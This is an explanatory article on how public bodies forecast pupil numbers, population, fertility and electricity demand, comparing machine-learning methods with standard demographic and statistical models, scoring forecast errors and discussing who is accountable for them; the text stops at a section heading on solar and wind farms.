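# Machine learning forecasts in public planning and accountability for their errors

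## What a planning forecast is and how it is judged

A planning forecast is a public body's statement of what it expects to happen, used to decide what to build, buy or staff. Education departments forecast pupil numbers, energy agencies forecast peak electricity demand, transport ministries forecast traffic, and welfare agencies forecast caseloads. Anyone with the records can later check a forecast against the outcome. Many forecasts still come from simple arithmetic or older statistical models. Machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer finds patterns in past cases, produces a growing share of the rest.

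The National Audit Office, which audits UK central government, set out the usual steps in forecasting in *Forecasting in government to achieve value for money* (2014). Analysts put data and assumptions into a model. Somebody may then use judgement to adjust the output, and the result is the forecast. Decision-makers weigh it alongside other factors, and once the outcome is known, the analysts compare it with the forecast to improve the next one. More than 70 of the office's own studies since 2010 had found weaknesses at one or more of these steps.

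### A council counts its future pupils

Section 14 of the Education Act 1996 requires councils in England to secure enough school places, a duty the Department for Education restates in *Local authority pupil planning areas* (2026). Every summer, each council sends the department a forecast of pupil numbers by year group and by planning area (a group of schools the council plans together). The forecasts run five years ahead for primary schools and seven for secondary schools, and the department uses them when allocating money for new places.

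In *School capacity (SCAP) survey 2026* (2026), the department recommends a forecasting method that needs only a spreadsheet. For the reception class, which children enter at four, the analyst multiplies the number of four-year-olds on family doctors' registers by the share who have taken up a state school place in recent years. In the department's worked example that share is steady at about 85%, so 540 children on the registers give a forecast of 459 pupils. For older classes the analyst uses a cohort progression ratio. If reception had 430 children one year and Year 1 had 440 the next, the ratio is 440/430, or 1.023. The analyst averages the ratios of several years and multiplies the number of children now in school by that average. The forecast for the final year is the least certain, because some of the children in it are not yet born when the council files its return. For that year,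 the department extends the recent growth in registrations, from 602 to 624, and forecasts 530 pupils.

A council that plans to spend millions of pounds on the basis of such a figure needs somebody to check it first. *The AQuA Book* (2025), written for central government by the Government Analysis Function, the UK civil service's network of analysts, sets out four roles that also suit a council. The commissioner, here perhaps the director of education, asks for the forecast, agrees the approach and accepts the result as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the method, runs it and does the first checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds more where needed, reports errors back and confirms to the approver that the work is sound. The approver, a senior officer, scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the checking was adequate. On a quick job one person may hold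 several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The council's leaders then decide whether to build, also considering land, money and what parents want.

### Forecast, projection, scenario and range

The figure that reaches those leaders may be a forecast, a projection or a scenario, and the differences matter when it turns out wrong. A forecast states what somebody expects to happen. A projection calculates what would happen if stated assumptions held. The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, has built a model for the Department for Education that projects pupil numbers from births and school censuses and leaves out new housing and planned changes to schools. A council that knows a large housing estate is about to open does not expect the projected number to come true. A projection becomes a forecast only when somebody adopts it as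 their expectation, but users often mistake it for a forecast when nobody has done so. A scenario is a projection under one of several sets of assumptions, such as the estate opening on time, two years late or never. Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so they show the council what could happen but not how likely it is.

A point forecast is a single number, such as 1,000 pupils. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Its ends are quantiles, or percentiles. Demand has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 90% chance of falling below the 90th, so the range between them is an 80% interval. Electricity planners instead use the probability of exceedance (POE), the chance that demand will be higher than a given level, so the 90th percentile is their 10% POE level. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the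 intervals. If only 60% of outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals, the intervals are too narrow. According to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, this is the common fault, partly because forecasters leave out the chance that they have picked the wrong model or that the world will change.

A forecast is different from a plan. The Department for Education tells councils to leave any margin for spare places out of their forecasts, even though every council needs some for families who move mid-year. Including that margin would hide how many pupils the council expects. A good forecast can still be followed by a bad plan. *AgenticCity-Bench* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task with tools) three years of enrolment and capacity records for 100 London schools and had them plan extra seats for the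 following year. Across all its tasks, which also included forecasting property prices and planning chargers for electric cars, it found a gap between what the agents understood and what they did. This was a research trial on past data, and no council built anything based on it.

### Written equations and learned patterns

An analyst using the cohort method decides in advance that next year's Year 1 will equal this year's reception class times a ratio, and uses data only to estimate the ratio. With machine learning, the analyst also uses data to determine most of the formula.

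Suppose several councils pooled their records, with each row holding what planners knew about one area in one year (births, doctors' registrations, homes under construction, current pupils) and the growth in pupils that followed. A random forest, a common method, builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a different random sample of the rows. To build a tree, the program finds the yes-or-no question that best separates high-growth rows from low-growth rows, such as whether more than 100 homes were under construction. It splits the rows on that question, then splits each part again until every branch holds a handful of similar rows. To forecast growth in a new area, it follows the answers down each tree to a branch, takes the average growth there, and averages the results across all the trees. The program estimates how new homes affect pupil numbers from the records, without a planner specifying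 the relationship.

A method like this can pick up combinations that no analyst thought to write down. But it needs many comparable cases, and it is hard to explain to a councillor why it gave a particular answer. The Government Analysis Function notes that machine learning models are often "black boxes", whose workings people cannot easily see or follow. A plain random forest also cannot forecast growth faster than any in its records, because each forecast is an average of past growth rates. A written equation has the opposite problem, since an analyst can project a rising ratio indefinitely. The Department for Education warns councils about this, because only so many children can realistically join a year group. The two kinds of model are not sharply distinct, since the cohort ratio also comes from past data and statisticians have a range of methods between a fixed formula and a forest.

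### Counting pupils and scoring people

The same techniques can be used to forecast a total or to predict what one person will do. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) sorts earlier research on university enrolment into studies that forecast total numbers and studies that predict individual students' choices. It argues that planners need something in between, a forecast of each degree programme's intake made before anyone has applied.

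In the school example, a model that gave each of the 540 children on the doctors' registers an 85% chance of taking a state school place would produce the right total, 459, but would not help predict which children would take one. The total is enough for planning classrooms, because errors about individual children cancel out. A welfare agency deciding which claims to check needs predictions about individual claims. It uses a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely one person or claim is to have a given outcome, and staff look first at the claims with the highest scores. Errors here don't cancel out, because each one leads staff either to check a person without cause or to let a faulty claim through.

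### From a forecast to a number of places

Suppose a council forecasts 1,000 pupils. The errors in its past forecasts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 80 pupils. Each missing place costs £9,000 in buses to distant schools and temporary classrooms, and each spare place costs £3,000 in upkeep and half-empty rooms. How many places should the council provide?

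Start from any number and consider adding one more place. If demand turns out higher than the current number, the extra place saves £9,000. If not, it wastes £3,000. With P as the chance that demand is higher, the place is worth adding as long as

9,000 × P > 3,000 × (1 − P),

which holds while P is above 25%. The council should therefore stop at the level that demand has a 25% chance of passing, the 75th percentile. In general the right percentile is the cost of a missing place divided by the sum of the two costs, here 9/(9+3) = 0.75. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem. *Choice under uncertainty* has a baker who loses $1.40 on every bagel she fails to sell for want of stock and 10 cents on every surplus one, and who should bake enough to meet all demand on 93% of days.

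On a normal distribution the 75th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so the council wants 1,000 + 0.674 × 80, or about 1,054 places. It would lose about £305,000 on average with that plan, compared with £383,000 if it built for the 1,000 pupils it expects. If its past errors had been twice as large, it would want 1,108 places for the same forecast. With the original errors but the two costs swapped, it would want 946. A council that has only the point forecast cannot work out any of these figures.

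Councils add school places in blocks, and one extra class in every year of a primary school adds 210. If the choice were between 1,000 and 1,210 places, the council would do better to stay at 1,000, because the larger school would cost it about £631,000 on average in mostly empty rooms. The council also needs the spread of likely outcomes to work this out.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

The simplest score is the percentage error, which the Department for Education asks councils to compute for their earlier forecasts:

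percentage error = 100 × (forecast − actual) ÷ actual

A result of 3 means the forecast was 3% too high. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which gives a forecast above the outcome a minus sign, so a reader has to check which convention is in use. *Error measures*, from the same online textbook, covers both. A forecaster scores well on this measure when the error is small relative to the outcome. The department treats anything within 2% either way as generally accurate, with some allowance where pupil numbers are volatile. Medway, a council in south-east England, aims for 1% in its *DfE Scorecards* paper.

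The department's *Local authority pupil forecast accuracy* gives the national results. For the school year 2025/26, councils' forecasts made one year ahead were 1.4% too high for primary schools and 1.3% too high for secondary schools. Those made three years ahead were 1.9% too high for primary schools and 3.2% too high for secondary schools, an overestimate of about 100,000 secondary pupils. Later forecasts are usually more accurate, but Derbyshire's primary forecast was 0.8% too high when made three years ahead and 1.7% too high when made one year ahead.

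A single national percentage can flatter, because one council's error of +5% cancels another's −5%. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) drops the signs before averaging:

MAPE = average of 100 × |forecast − actual| ÷ actual

MAPE favors forecasts that are close in percentage terms across many areas, large or small, but it can penalize high forecasts more than low ones. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of teaching slides from a forecasting network, gives an example in which a forecast of 50 when the truth is 100 has an error of 50%, while a forecast of 100 when the truth is 50 has an error of 100%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, pointed out that the error on a low forecast can never pass 100%, whereas the error on a high one has no limit. A forecaster rewarded for a low MAPE therefore has an incentive to forecast low.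 That is the wrong direction for the invented council, where a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, suits the council better. For a forecast q of the percentile p (written as a fraction) and an outcome y:

loss = p × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q

A forecaster gets the lowest average loss by reporting the percentile she believes in. At p = 0.75, each pupil above the forecast adds 0.75 to the loss and each pupil below it adds 0.25. Multiplying these by £12,000 gives the council's costs of £9,000 and £3,000. A machine learning model trained to minimise this loss at p = 0.75 produces the 75th percentile directly.

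For a whole range there is the interval score, or Winkler score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it term by term for COVID-19 forecasts. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval, if it does)

A lower score is better, so the best forecast is the narrowest range that contains the outcome. The hypothetical council's 80% interval runs from 897 to 1,103 pupils. Its α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 points for each pupil outside the interval. If 1,040 pupils arrive, the council's score is just the width of its interval, 206, while a rival that forecast 950 to 1,050 scores 100. If 1,120 arrive, the council scores 376 and the rival 800.

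Coverage alone can mislead. Bracher and colleagues compared two seasonal flu models whose 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of outcomes. The first model's coverage was closer to the stated 80%, but the second did better on a weighted form of the interval score because its ranges were about as narrow and its penalties for misses were smaller.

These scores mean little without a baseline, a simple method that a more complicated one should beat, and a back-test, in which the model gets only the data available at some past date. The Office for National Statistics back-tested its pupil model from 2017/18 and compared the results with councils' forecasts. The councils were more accurate in many cases, presumably because they knew about local housing. The plain projection was more accurate in many others, and the Department for Education suspects that some councils had counted pupils from new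 housing twice, because their cohort ratios already included them.

### Why forecasts miss, and who has to explain

That double counting is an error in the model's structure. The other two broad sources of error are the model's assumptions and its arithmetic. The department's example of a wrong assumption is a council that assumes 2% growth in every year group although that growth has never occurred. The National Audit Office found that an arithmetical error had added about 32,000 to the number of new homes a government bonus scheme was forecast to deliver over ten years.

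Wrong inputs are a separate source of error. Doctors' registers, for example, may still list children who have moved away, and even a sound method will then give a wrong forecast. The third source is changed conditions, when the period a model forecasts differs from the period it learned from. Primary pupil numbers in England rose every year from 2009/10 to 2018/19, from 3.8 million to 4.4 million, and then began to fall. Any model fitted only to the rising years would have had no data suggesting the fall. By 2024/25, primary schools had nearly 670,000 more places than pupils, according to the department's *School capacity*. Councils build ahead of demand and need some spare places, so forecasting error accounts for only part of that surplus, and nobody has measured how much.

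Analysts cannot tell from the outcome alone which source caused a forecast's error. They can narrow down the cause by rerunning the old model with corrected inputs, because any error that remains comes from the model or from a change in conditions. The cause matters for assigning responsibility as well as for fixing the problem, since an analyst who misplaced a formula is more at fault than one who failed to foresee a fall in births.

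The definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) suits this question. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a difficult appearance in front of television cameras. For Bovens they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information.

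Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The Department for Education publishes every council's forecast errors in its *Local authority school places scorecards*. Publication becomes accountability in Bovens's sense only if some body, such as a committee of councillors, can summon the responsible officers, question them about a 3% error and act on their answers. In his account, the actors who must explain themselves are individuals or organisations. A machine learning model is neither, so the officials who commissioned, built, checked and approved it have the duty to explain its forecast, even when none of them can follow how it produced the number.

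## Forecasts of population

The cohort progression ratio that English councils use for pupils is a shortened form of the method behind most official population forecasts. The ratio lumps together everything that changes the size of a year group. The full version, the cohort-component method, keeps births, deaths and migration apart and forecasts each one by age and sex. Goes and Engelhardt (2026), in *Probabilistic population forecasts for small regions*, start from the accounting identity underneath it:

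population next year = population now + births − deaths + people moving in − people moving out

An analyst forecasts a population one age group at a time. In a hypothetical town with 2,000 women aged 30, if 1,999 survive the year and 41 more women of that age move in than move out, there will be 2,040 women aged 31 next year. If women aged 30 have 0.09 births each on average, they add 180 babies. The analyst calculates births for women of every other childbearing age in the same way, splits the babies into boys and girls in a fixed ratio, and moves the whole population up a year. She then repeats the process from the new figures. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN Population Division did this for 237 countries and areas, one year at a time, up to 2100.

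### From people to homes, classrooms and care

Planners use a further set of rates to estimate the homes and services a projected population will need. Suppose the town's projection adds 1,000 people aged 25 to 34, and 45% of people that age head a household. The housing team then plans for 450 more homes. If the projection also adds 500 people over 85, and 12% of that age group receive council-funded care costing £15,000 a year each, the care budget needs another £900,000 a year. These rates are also assumptions, so a council can forecast its population correctly and still plan for the wrong number of homes.

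Forecasts for different services rely on different parts of the population calculation. Nearly everyone who will be over 85 in fifteen years is already over 70, so a care forecast depends mostly on death rates. A forecast of reception classes six years ahead depends on children who have not been born yet. Housing demand depends heavily on young adults, who are the most likely to move.

Migration is harder to forecast than births or deaths. In *Improving small area population projections*, a review of Australian practice, Baker, Coffee and colleagues (2024) point out that birth and death rates can stay fairly stable for long periods, while migration changes abruptly with policy, the economy and unforeseen events. Good figures on moves within Australia come only from the census, every five years. Local forecasts can also be circular. Forecasters often work from the number of homes that developers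 and governments plan to build, and state targets for housing and population can feed into their assumptions. A council may then cite the forecast as evidence for a housing target that the forecast was partly based on.

### The United Nations model of births

Births matter most for forecasts several decades long. Demographers measure them with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a rich country's population stable in the long run, leaving migration aside.

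The UN forecasts this rate with a statistical model named BayesTFR. It divides each country's history into phases: high fertility, a long decline, and whatever comes after the decline. During the decline, the yearly fall depends on how high fertility still is, along a curve whose shape demographers chose in advance. The program estimates a separate curve for each country but pulls all of them towards a common world pattern, so that countries with few data borrow from the rest. After the decline, the model switches to a simpler rule:

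next year's rate = μ + ρ × (this year's rate − μ) + a random shock

Here μ is the country's long-run fertility level, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly fertility returns to it. For illustration, if μ is 1.7 and ρ is 0.95, fertility of 1.3 births per woman would rise to about 1.5 in fifteen years, on average. The UN runs the model thousands of times with different random shocks and parameters, and takes its 80% and 95% intervals from the spread of the results.

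Under this rule, any country below its μ will therefore tend to recover. The evidence for the rule is thin. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* that demographers first estimated this phase from 21 countries where fertility had risen after its long decline, 19 of them European. Fertility in much of Europe fell below 1.3 births per woman in the 1990s and then rose, partly because the trend towards later births slowed.

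Most of those recoveries did not last. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had dropped below 1.5 births per woman. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of the 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

The projections differ mainly over the period after fertility has declined. The UN projects a world fertility rate of about 1.8 births per woman in 2100. The Wittgenstein Centre, a Vienna-based research group that relies on panels of experts, projects about 1.7. The Global Burden of Disease project, run from a US university institute, links fertility to schooling, contraception, child deaths and population density, and projects 1.59.

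### A neural network trained on 230 countries

Ciganda and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, built a small neural network, NeuralTFR, to forecast fertility from the historical record without assuming that fertility would recover. They trained it on 55,194 fertility estimates covering 230 countries and territories from 1950 to 2025. About two-thirds of these are indirect estimates, which demographers work out from censuses and surveys instead of registered births.

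The training data are overlapping windows from each country's history, with twelve years as input and up to fifteen following years to predict. For every input year, the network receives the fertility level and the change since the year before. It does not receive the country's name or income, or any rule about phases, and it trains on the windows of all countries together.

NeuralTFR is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary, in this case 16 numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, updates the summary for each of the twelve years, and trained "gates" control how much of the old summary remains after each update. The second half, the decoder, starts from the finished summary and forecasts one year at a time. For each year it gives five quantiles (the 2.5th, 10th, 50th, 90th and 97.5th percentiles) and uses the 50th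 percentile as the starting point for the next year. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the 95% interval, and the 10th and 90th form the 80% interval. Training adjusts the network to lower its quantile loss.

To decide how long to train, the researchers held back the last ten years of data and found when further training stopped helping. They then trained a new network on all the data for that long. They repeated the procedure ten times from different random starts and took the median of the ten forecasts.

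### How it compared with the UN model

Ciganda and colleagues back-tested every model from 1995, 2000 and 2006, each time training it on data up to that year and scoring fifteen years of forecasts for the same 144 populations. They refitted BayesTFR, the UN's model, using its public software with default settings, so the results do not measure the accuracy of the figures the UN published at the time.

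NeuralTFR and BayesTFR had similar point accuracy, with typical errors of 8.4% and 9.0% on a version of MAPE that divides each error by the average of forecast and outcome. Extending each country's recent trend gave an error of 12.6%. The difference between NeuralTFR and BayesTFR could be due to chance. It is about 0.01 births per woman, compared with BayesTFR's typical error of 0.17.

NeuralTFR's intervals were slightly better, with Winkler scores 6–7% lower than BayesTFR's. Ciganda and colleagues warn that their tests make the comparison look more certain than it is, because they treat the 144 populations as independent when fertility in neighbouring countries often moves together.

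Larger differences appear once the countries are split by their fertility at the start:

- **Below 1.5 births per woman.** BayesTFR's forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average and by 0.12 in the last five years. NeuralTFR's percentage errors were about a fifth smaller, and its 80% intervals still contained 80% of outcomes in years 11 to 15.
- **From 1.5 to 2.1.** Coverage of BayesTFR's 80% intervals fell to about 63% in years 11 to 15. Over the whole fifteen years, nearly 20% of outcomes lay below the intervals, where 10% should have.
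- **At 2.1 or above.** All the leading models came close to 80% coverage in the later years, but their central forecasts were about 0.1 too low.

In countries with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1, a planner who used the bottom of the UN model's range as a cautious case for primary schools would have seen fertility fall below it about one time in five. The recovery built into the model probably explains much of this. Historically, fertility tended to fall over the next fifteen years if it started above about 1.5 and to rise if it started below. BayesTFR put the dividing line at 1.66, so it forecast small rises in countries where fertility fell on average. NeuralTFR put the line at 1.42.

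NeuralTFR's forecasts for East Asia were badly wrong. In 2006 fertility was below 1.2 births per woman in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. BayesTFR and NeuralTFR both forecast a rise in all four, but fertility fell. People there were marrying later and less often, and births outside marriage did not make up the difference as they had in much of Europe. The network had almost no earlier cases like these to train on, which is another example of the problem of changed conditions.

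The test dates may also make both models' forecasts of recovery look more accurate than they are. Several recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the test periods that began in 2000 and 2006 ended. In 60 cases, a population's fertility started below 1.5 and was higher fifteen years later. In 51 of those cases, it had dropped below 1.5 by the most recent count.

### Why a simple regression did about as well

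To investigate what the trained network was doing, Ciganda and colleagues then ran 28 made-up fertility histories through it, combining seven final levels with four steady trends. The network always forecast a rise in fertility over fifteen years when a history ended at 1.2 or below, and a fall when it ended at 1.6 or above. The trend affected the size of the change but never its direction.

A second test replaced each country's real twelve-year history with a flat line at its latest value. The loss rose by only 2.3%, which suggests that the network depended little on complicated patterns in that history. The increase was about 10% in the first two forecast years and had almost vanished by the fifteenth.

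The network relied mostly on the current fertility rate, so the researchers could write the relationship down as an equation. They fitted a spline regression, an ordinary regression whose line can bend at set points, to the same pooled histories. Its inputs are the current rate and the last three yearly changes. The regression's typical error was 8.3%, about the same as the network's 8.4%, and the two models' 80% intervals also scored about the same.

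A straight-line regression with the same inputs had an error of 9.7%, because it forecast decline at every level of fertility, even the lowest. Modeling the bend reduced the error by more than a percentage point. Pooling the countries probably reduced it more, because the trend model that treated each country separately did worst, but no test isolates the effect of pooling. The network's remaining advantage was in its 95% intervals, which scored about 4% better than the spline's.

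The spline has two drawbacks. The researchers designed it after seeing the network's forecasts for the test years, so its back-test was not fully blind. It also needed a smoothing step that ties each forecast year to its neighbours. For the lowest-fertility countries, this step raised the share of outcomes in years 11 to 15 that fell within the spline's 80% intervals from 62% to just under 80%.

The spline is still more useful to a public body than the recurrent network. An office could publish the spline's coefficients, and a committee could ask why the line bends where it does. Neither is practical with a recurrent network, even one this small.

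Fertility forecasts depend on the choice of model. Ciganda and colleagues retrained the models on data up to 2023 and compared forecasts for 130 countries and territories in 2038. NeuralTFR puts 58 of them below 1.5 births per woman, the spline 50, and the UN's published projections 42. For the 43 that were between 1.5 and 2.1 in 2023, NeuralTFR forecasts an average fall of 0.15 by 2038, and the UN forecasts 0.05. In a country now at 1.7, that difference of 0.1 is roughly 6% of births, and a similar share of reception places four or five years later.

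Some economists think the UN's population projections are much too high. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility was probably already below the replacement rate. The UN's central projection is that this will happen two decades from now. They project that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN projects that it will rise to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

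### Towns and neighbourhoods

Councils need population forecasts for small areas because national totals do not show where people will live. These forecasts inform decisions to build schools and hospitals, models of transport and water demand, and in some countries the redrawing of electoral boundaries (Wilson, Grossman and colleagues, 2021, *Methods for Small Area Population Forecasts*). Small areas are hard to forecast because local data are patchy, boundaries move, and one new housing estate can double a neighbourhood's population. Errors are larger for smaller populations and rise quickly below about 10,000 people. Many forecasters therefore extrapolate an area's total population without modelling births and deaths.

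In *Can machine learning improve small area population forecasts?* (2022), Grossman, Bandara and colleagues tested machine learning on 2,066 areas in Australia, with a median population of about 9,100, and 2,053 in New Zealand, with a median of about 2,050. Every method forecast the final five years of data from earlier records.

Four of the methods were standard demographic formulas, such as assuming that an area keeps a constant share of the national population. The machine learning method was gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. The researchers tried it in two ways, with one model for all the areas together and with a separate model for each area. These are the median errors after five years:

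| Method | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Trend formula (straight line for growing areas, exponential for shrinking ones) | 3.30% | 4.36% |
| Constant share of national population | 6.18% | 3.77% |
| Boosted trees, one model for all areas | 3.84% | 3.09% |
| Boosted trees, a separate model for each area | 11.07% | 12.31% |
| Average of the four demographic formulas | 3.42% | 3.94% |
| The same average with the pooled boosted trees added | 3.22% | 3.70% |

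Pooling data across areas mattered even more for population than for fertility. About twenty yearly figures per area are far too few to train boosted trees, and the separate models for each area were several times worse than a simple spreadsheet formula. The pooled model was more accurate than every other method in New Zealand, where areas tend to change in similar ways, but less accurate than the simple trend formula in Australia, where areas differ more.

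Adding the machine learning forecast to a combination of forecasts improved the result in both countries, whichever way Grossman and colleagues combined them. The gain was small, about 0.2 percentage points in Australia, or some 19 people in an area of median size. The stronger argument for combining is that the averages produced fewer very bad forecasts than the single methods. Grossman and colleagues think working demographers often care more about that than about a slightly lower typical error.

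Researchers have since used boosted trees to forecast the populations of US census tracts by age and sex, with lower errors than the cohort-ratio shortcut. But in 2024 Baker and colleagues still described machine learning for small areas as being in its early stages, and a 2026 method by Goes and Engelhardt does not use it for forecasting. Goes and Engelhardt built Bayesian models of births, deaths and migration for 13 districts of Bavaria with between 40,000 and 150,000 people each. Their forecasts beat the standard alternatives on data not used to fit the models.

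Goes and Engelhardt also checked their forecast intervals, which Grossman and colleagues did not do. They fitted the mortality part of their model to data from 2000–2014 and forecast deaths for 2015–2017. The 95% intervals contained 97% of the actual counts, so they were slightly too wide. Three years is a short test, and deaths are easier to forecast than migration.

A forecaster without a Bayesian model can build a range from the errors of past forecasts. In trials on US counties, this gave a fair idea of how large the next errors would be but little idea of whether forecasts would be too high or too low. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) instead applies the percentage spread from a simple time-series model to an existing cohort-component forecast. For Estonia in 2050, this gives 970,580 people, with a 95%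 range from about 559,000 to 1,382,000. The paper also gives 66% intervals, because 95% intervals may be too wide to be useful. It compares the widths of its ranges with those of Bayesian ranges, but similar widths do not show that either range will contain the outcome.

### Australia's missing 613,000 people

The Australian Bureau of Statistics published high, medium and low population projections from a 2017 base. Users generally treat the medium one as the most likely. It projected a population of 26,301,274 for Australia in 2021, which was 613,195 more than the actual figure of 25,688,079.

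Australia closed its borders during the pandemic, so very few people could move there for two of the four years. Baker and colleagues, who made the comparison, put the total error at 2.4% and call the projection reliable because they class any error within 10% as small. That range is five times as wide as the 2% the Department for Education applies to English councils' pupil forecasts.

It also hides the error in projected growth, which matters to planners because they build mainly for growth. The projection was for the population to grow by 1.7 million between 2017 and 2021, but more than a third of that growth did not happen. At 2.5 people per home, the shortfall is equivalent to about 245,000 homes.

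The error also varied by state and age. The projection was 5.4% too high for Victoria and 3.9% too high for New South Wales, the two most populous states, but 4.9% too low for Tasmania. For some single years of age in Victoria, it was off by 21%. The largest errors were among young children and young adults, the groups that nurseries, universities and landlords plan for.

Baker and colleagues report that the error led to a widespread rethink of how far policy can rely on such projections. The figures do not show which schools or roads Australian governments approved too early because of the projections. More machine learning would not have prevented the error, because nothing in the Australian record up to 2017 resembled a closed border. A range or a scenario with very low migration would have served planners better.

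The bureau also makes it harder to say who made an error, because it publishes its figures with the notice "These projections are not predictions or forecasts." On that reading, whichever state or council planned on the medium projection made the mistaken forecast.

### Which statistical offices use machine learning

None of the official projections described here came from machine learning. Baker and colleagues found that the Australian Bureau of Statistics and every state and territory government use the cohort-component method for large areas, and simpler formulas and land-supply data for small ones. They report that the national offices of most developed countries, including the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, also use standard demographic methods. The US Census Bureau had been testing simulation and Bayesian techniques. These findings date from 2024, and some offices may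 have changed their methods since.

The UN's forecasts are the hardest to classify as machine learning or not. Its Bayesian models pool data from many countries and estimate their parameters by computer, much as machine learning does, and in 2024 the Population Division extended the probabilistic approach to migration for every country. But demographers chose the shape of the fertility curves beforehand, so BayesTFR, the fertility model, is closer to a written equation than to a random forest. UN staff also overrode the default path for migration in some countries and for mortality in others.

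Grossman and colleagues suggest some practical reasons for the caution. The older formulas are easier to explain and need only two past population counts and sometimes a national forecast. Anybody in the planning office can rerun them in Excel.

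## Forecasts of electricity and water demand

Electricity companies took up machine learning decades before most public planners, and some were forecasting the next day's demand with neural networks in the 1990s. They use it mostly to forecast demand over the next few hours and days. Forecasts for ten years ahead or more, which are used to decide what power stations and lines to build, still rely heavily on regressions, surveys, consultants and the stated plans of large customers.

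Much of the difference between short-term and long-term forecasts comes from how often they can be checked. A model of hourly demand has 8,760 outcomes a year to learn from, and its operator knows within a day how far off it was. Peak demand for the year provides only one outcome, and an operator who forecasts it ten years ahead has to wait ten years to measure the error. By then, the operator will usually have replaced the forecast several times.

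### Tomorrow's demand

Grid operators have to match generation to consumption at every moment, so they need to know a day ahead which power stations should be ready. A typical model for forecasting demand learns from a table in which each row is one past hour. The columns hold the temperature, the humidity, the hour, the day of the week, whether it was a holiday, and demand at the same hour a day and a week earlier. Boosted trees and neural networks both work well on this kind of table. To forecast tomorrow, the operator fills in 24 new rows with weather forecasts and the latest demand figures, and the model predicts demand for each hour.

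Errors in weather forecasts cause errors in the short-term demand forecasts that use them. Suppose demand at 5 pm last Tuesday was 8,000 MW on a 30°C day, and the weather service forecasts 35°C for this Tuesday. In past summers, demand at that hour on a working day has been about 150 MW higher for each extra degree, so the model predicts about 8,750 MW. If the temperature only reaches 33°C, demand will be nearer 8,450 MW. The forecast will then be about 3.6% too high, even though the model had the effect of heat exactly right.

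On a large grid, a good day-ahead forecast of demand is typically off by 1–3%, and an hour-ahead forecast by less. The simple baseline to beat is demand at the same hour a week earlier, adjusted for temperature. Errors tend to be larger on small grids and on days of extreme weather, when the operator has the least generation to spare.

Rooftop solar panels have made those days harder to forecast. The operator sees only the demand left after households use their own solar power, so on a sunny afternoon it doesn't see part of the air-conditioning load. If clouds move in, that load can shift to the grid within an hour. In Queensland, the peak output of small solar systems grew from about 1.5 GW in 2018 to about 5 GW in 2025, according to WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD*.

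That happened on 22 January 2024. Dense cloud moved across the south-east of the state late on a hot, humid afternoon, and rooftop solar output fell by more than 1,500 MW in an hour, the steepest drop of the summer. Spare generation in the region fell to as little as 425 MW. The University of Queensland's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM* adds that it might have fallen further if a scheme to cut customers' use had not started and if several local network faults had not disconnected other customers.

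Australia's market operator can call on its last emergency reserves at short notice only after it has forecast a shortage. WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events* describes this as a central problem on the day it examines. A forecast error of a few hundred megawatts would barely affect an annual average, but at 5 pm on such a day it can determine whether the operator calls the reserves in time.

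### The 2020 lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments closed offices, schools and factories, and electricity demand in several European countries fell by well over a tenth within days. Models trained on earlier years still treated a Tuesday as an ordinary working day, but people were at home, getting up later and cooking lunch. As a result, the forecasts were too high day after day.

Operators had some quick remedies. They could label weekdays as Sundays or holidays, or retrain the model with more weight on the latest weeks. A more systematic remedy is to correct the model by its own recent errors. Suppose it forecasts 50,000 MW and demand is 43,000 MW, or 0.86 of the forecast. The operator keeps a correction factor, which starts at 1, and each day moves it 30% of the way towards the latest ratio:

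new factor = old factor + 0.3 × (latest ratio − old factor)

After one day the correction factor is 0.958. After a week it is about 0.872, which reduces a 16% overestimate to just over 1%. The Kalman filter applies the same idea to each effect in the model separately, so the effect of a Tuesday can change while the effect of a cold morning stays the same.

The 30% share is a judgement. A higher share lets the model recover faster from a lockdown, but it also makes the model overreact to unusual days. The correction worked in 2020 because new outcomes arrived every hour. A ten-year forecast made in 2019 could not be corrected this way and could only be replaced.

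### A software update and 34 solar and wind farms

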